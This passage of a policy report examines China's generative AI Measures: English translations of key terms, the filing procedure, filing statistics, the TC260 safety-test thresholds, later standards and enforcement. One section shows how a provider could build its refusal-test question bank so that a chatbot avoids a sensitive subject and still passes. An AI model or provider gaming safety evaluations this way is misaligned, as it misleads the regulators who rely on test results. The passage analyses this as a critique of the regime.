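The term 备案 in Article 17 literally means putting something on record. It appears as "filing" in China Law Translate, Digital Policy Alert and Sidley's copy, and as "registration" in Digital Watch. "Filing" is the better choice because local offices run a separate procedure called 登记, the ordinary Chinese word for registration.

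"Filing" can refer to more than one thing. Haldanes (2024), a Hong Kong law firm, describes two filing tracks, one for algorithms and another for generative AI models. Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, so readers can't learn about the model track from any translation. Readers also can't tell from the English word how much power officials have to refuse a filing. Article 23 uses a different word, 许可 (permit), for approvals that other laws require.

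#### 分类分级: by type and by level

Article 3 calls for 分类分级 regulation of generative AI services. 分类 means sorting things into types, and 分级 means ranking them by level. Under this approach, some services should face stricter rules than others. The Measures don't define the types or levels, and Article 16 leaves the detailed rules to the agencies. Article 3 doesn't mention risk, though risk would be an obvious basis for the levels.

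China Law Translate uses "graded management by category" in Article 3 and "by type and grade" in Articles 6 and 16 for the same Chinese phrase, which hides the repetition. Sidley's copy has "classified and hierarchical supervision" in Article 3 and the confusing "classification and classification" in Article 6. "Classified" is a risky choice because English readers may take it to mean secret. In Article 6, where the phrase describes how the government should open its data to the public, that reading would reverse the meaning. "Regulation by type and level" is clumsy but hard to misread.

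### How one word can hide a duty

A company preparing a chatbot for the Chinese public might use a larger model instead of human annotators to label answers as good or bad, then train the chatbot on those labels. If its compliance officer read only China Law Translate's text, where Article 8 begins "When manual tagging is conducted", the officer could conclude that the article doesn't apply.

In the Chinese text, the condition is that the provider carries out data annotation, and it does not mention people. Under that wording, the company must still write clear labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy, although the duties to train and supervise annotators would hardly apply.

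An inspection could reveal the mistake, because Article 19 lets officials require an explanation of the annotation rules and this company would have no rules. It could argue that annotation means work by people, since the Measures don't define the term and Article 8 goes on to discuss staff. But the CAC deleted the word for "by people" between April and July, which weakens that argument. An officer who had also looked at Digital Policy Alert's version or either machine-made copy would have seen "data annotation" or "data labeling" and known to check the Chinese.

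### Which version to use

For general reading and quotation, China Law Translate's own page is the best place to start. It is free and links to the CAC's Chinese text. It also indicates in brackets that the Measures apply to the mainland, while most other versions have only "the territory of the People's Republic of China". Its Articles 4, 6, 8, 11 and 19 need the corrections in the table above before being quoted. AGORA's copy is convenient for searching alongside other AI laws, but its dates and summary need checking.

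Digital Watch's copy is the most useful check on China Law Translate. It is the only one of the four versions in the table that gets all seven terms right, despite its use of "make" and "registration". But it is a poor text to cite because its translator is not named. Sidley's copy is useful mainly as a further check, because its grammar is faulty in places.

Digital Policy Alert's version is adequate for a quick overview but not for listing a provider's duties. Lawyers who already subscribe to LexisNexis China or China Law & Practice can use those versions for a second opinion, though LexisNexis China's Article 4 contains errors. Baughman's translation suits readers who study the Measures as part of Chinese strategy.

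Anyone tracing how the rules changed should compare the Chinese texts, using Zhong Lun's table as a guide, or at least compare English versions of the draft and final text by the same translator. A company deciding whether it complies needs a lawyer who can read the Chinese text.

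## August 2023 to November 2026: how the rules are applied

Article 17 of the Measures requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC, but even the Chinese text doesn't specify what they must test or what counts as a pass. Those details come from the CAC's notices and technical documents by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee.

### Launching a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public.

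The company must first decide whether Article 17 applies. A tool for its own staff would fall outside the Measures because it isn't offered to the public, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide, warns that "the public" is interpreted very widely. The company must also judge whether its chatbot has public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization, terms the Measures don't define. A chatbot that discusses any subject with anyone probably does, while a tool that only removes the background from product photos has a better case for exemption.

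Next, the company assesses itself or hires an outside agency to do so, under the Basic Safety Requirements that TC260 published in February 2024. The assessor goes through every provision on training data, the model and safety measures, and marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for checking legality must all sign the report. The report may conclude that the company only partly meets the requirements, if it explains the failures. The Requirements do not specify whether officials will accept such a report.

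The company then applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, gives this route for both filing and registration. When the filing is complete, the national CAC adds the chatbot to its public list. The company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. It must also assess the model again after any important update.

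A second company that builds a travel assistant on this chatbot's model only has to register with the local office, because its app calls a model already on the list. The 2024 requirements also obliged anyone building on another firm's foundation model to use a filed one, which ruled out any foreign model that nobody had filed in China.

Zhang cites two lawyers, Lizhi Yuan and Lei Zhu, who found the assessment involved in filing more stringent than earlier assessments of online services because it requires more detail and more time.

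### How many services have filed

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The February totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), the August totals from the business news outlet Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October totals from the CAC's notice. The December figures are the February totals minus the new entries for January and February, and the June figures are the August totals minus the new entries for July and August.

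In ten months the number of filed services grew by two-thirds, while the number of registered applications more than doubled. The two lists grew by almost the same amount in January and February, but in September and October the local offices registered 224 applications while the CAC added 133 services. The most likely reason is that more companies are building on existing models instead of training their own, but a campaign to register applications that were already running would produce the same pattern.

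The totals are cumulative, so they don't show how many of these services still operate. They also don't show how many applicants officials turned away.

### The tests behind the assessment

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime and a research institute of the public security ministry were among the organisations that drafted the TC260 requirements, so some of the largest providers helped to write the tests they have to pass.

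An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, and false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failures in sensitive services such as medical information: answers that are badly wrong and answers that are no help

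In the introduction to its translation, CSET notes that several of these risks are widely recognised abroad, while the guidance on questions about China's political system and history is specific to the country's censored internet.

The main tests are these:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
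| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | no more than 5% refused |

The provider must also check each source of training data, such as a website, both before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks, the provider can't use that source. If the share is 5 per cent or less, the provider can use the source but must filter that material out. The requirements also forbid providers to collect pages whose owners have barred web crawlers, or to train on information that the authorities have blocked.

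To test the model's answers, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. The assessor draws 1,000 questions for human review, then draws again for a keyword check and again for a check by classification software. A chatbot can pass with 100 risky answers out of 1,000. These questions target the risks, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But Article 4 of the Measures bans such content with no allowance for errors, so a chatbot that passes the test can still break the rules.

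#### The refusal test in numbers

The refusal test uses two more banks of questions, which the provider also writes. One contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer. The assessor draws 300 questions from each. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second.

The questions a chatbot should answer cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. If the provider spreads its questions evenly across these subjects, about 23 of the 300 will be about history, so a chatbot that refuses every history question will fail.

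But the provider needs only 20 questions on each subject in a bank of 500. If it includes 20 on history, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300. The chatbot could refuse all 12 and would usually still pass if it answered everything else. The test is therefore good at catching a chatbot that avoids many subjects, but a provider can design its bank so that the chatbot avoids one sensitive subject without failing.

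#### Chips and long-term risks

One clause, which has little to do with content, requires providers to assess the supply chain for the chips, software, tools and computing power they use, focusing on whether supplies are continuous and stable. CSET points out that the October 2023 draft had no such clause. The requirements contain no explanation for it, but US export controls had already restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

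TC260 also told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The tests do not measure any of these abilities.

### The national standard of 2025

On 25 April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard that builds on the TC260 document. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025.

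DLA Piper lists the standard among China's recommended standards, whereas the legal scholars Zou and Zhang call the 2024 requirements mandatory. The difference matters less in practice than it seems to. Departing from a recommended standard isn't an offence in itself, but this one supports filing and registration, according to its introduction, so a company that needs a place on the CAC's list would take a risk by ignoring it.

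The pass marks are the same as in 2024. The main text keeps the 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers, but the other pass marks, the sample sizes and the rules for question banks are now in an appendix "for reference", which gives companies more room to argue for their own methods.

The standard drops several clauses from the 2024 text, including those on the supply chain, long-term risks and blocked information. The 2024 text required providers to act against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, but under the standard each provider sets its own threshold. The standard also drops the duty to build on a filed model, though this may change little because the lighter registration route is still only for apps that call a filed model.

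The standard adds checks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also has a new section on models that run on a user's device. These models must screen their output with a keyword list, keep logs and receive regular updates. This section already matters because ten of the services that completed filing between July and October 2026 run on phones.

The standard defines data annotation as labelling done "manually or automatically". This further weakens the argument that Article 8 of the Measures, which China Law Translate's English version limits to "manual tagging", doesn't cover labels made by software.

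### Annotation and training data

Two further standards cover annotation and training data in more detail. CSET appears to have translated only the drafts of April 2024.

The annotation draft, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, distinguishes labels that teach a model to do a task from labels that teach it to answer safely. Safety entries should make up at least 30 per cent of the annotated data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular uses. If more than 5 per cent of the safety entries break the rules, the company must discard the whole batch. For example, a company would have to discard a batch of 10,000 entries, 3,000 of them on safety, if 151 of the safety entries broke the rules.

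The draft also divides the work among annotators, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors. Nobody may hold two of these roles in the same task. In one example, a user asks how to run a red light safely. The good answer explains that this is illegal and dangerous, while the bad answer advises the user to avoid surveillance cameras and drive through when no other vehicles are near.

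The draft on training data, also from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is mostly about keeping records. Every item must carry a note of its origin, such as a web address, the name of a dataset or, for material from a user, the user's identification number. If another AI model generated the item, the company must record which version it used and when. An inspector could use these notes to check whether a developer had trained its model on a competitor's output.

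The final version keeps the duty to label each item's source, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*, 2025).

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks after that date, CSET had still not found a public copy of the full text or of the final annotation standard, although China had issued both in April. CSET called such delays a "step backward in transparency". They also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether companies comply.

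### Compliance and enforcement

CSET doubts that companies will follow the standards closely, but it gives no figures on compliance. The filing requirement gives companies a reason to follow them, since a company must submit an assessment report before it can join the list. But a company that writes its own test questions and marks the answers itself can produce a good report for a mediocre chatbot. The effect of the tests depends on how carefully officials check the reports, and the CAC's notices don't describe those checks.

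The filing figures also provide little information about punishment. Zhang mentions one large intervention from the summer of 2023, when Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the Measures took effect. Earlier that year, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Both episodes predate the Measures, so they show that officials were willing to act against chatbots, but not how they use the new rules.

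DLA Piper says officials can blacklist companies and suspend business licences, in addition to imposing the penalties in the Measures. It doesn't name any company that officials have punished under the Measures, but a general guide to the law wouldn't usually list cases, so this is not evidence that officials have been lenient.

### Do the rules protect the public?

Zhang argues that the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection. In her view, they mostly repeat existing law and mainly serve as a signal. Agencies and courts have wide discretion in applying the rules, so a text that favours growth encourages them to be lenient with AI companies and reassures investors. She warns that regulation could fall behind the technology until an accident happens.

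The standards issued after Zhang's 2024 paper weaken part of her argument. They give companies specific duties that the Measures lack, such as letting users opt out, in four clicks or fewer, of having their conversations used for training. Sixteen of the 31 risks concern discrimination or violations of people's rights. But the duties protect people only if companies carry them out, and no published evidence settles whether they do. The rapid growth in filings fits Zhang's view that the rules give the industry plenty of freedom.

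Zou and Zhang (Lu Zhang, a different scholar) focus on gaps that make the Measures hard to apply. They argue that many provisions are too general, including the duty to make output accurate and reliable. They also note that the definition of a provider covers both a model's developer and a company that merely builds a service on the model. The registration route has since eased this problem for app makers, but only at launch.

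Their other objections still stand. The Measures rely on officials to act and don't specify how a person harmed by a chatbot could win compensation, or who would have to prove what caused the harm. They also provide no appeal for a user whose account a provider closes by mistake. Technical standards can't easily fill these gaps, because they set out what providers should do and give users no right to sue.

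### Later rules

China has added several rules since 2023 without replacing the Measures.

Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file metadata. Online platforms must restrict the spread of unlabelled content. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical details.

**Cybersecurity Law, January 2026.** A general clause on AI in the amended law commits the government to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. DLA Piper suggests it could prepare the way for further AI regulations.

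On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other authorities adopted interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. They apply to chatbots that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers must step in when users show signs of addiction, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. These services must still file under the 2023 Measures, and the 133 services that filed in September and October included one of them.

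**Internet information services, draft of July 2026.** The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reopened consultation on a revision of the State Council's general rules for online services and took comments until 2 August. The draft would require providers to check users' real identities and would ban false or misleading information that disrupts the economic or social order. The CAC had dropped similar clauses from the Measures in 2023. If the State Council adopts the revision, both rules could apply to chatbots under a regulation that ranks above the Measures.

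The Measures remain in force, apparently without amendment. The Cyberspace Administration of China cited them as the basis for its filing work in its notice of 20 November 2026. DLA Piper mentions no changes to them. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation but sets no date.
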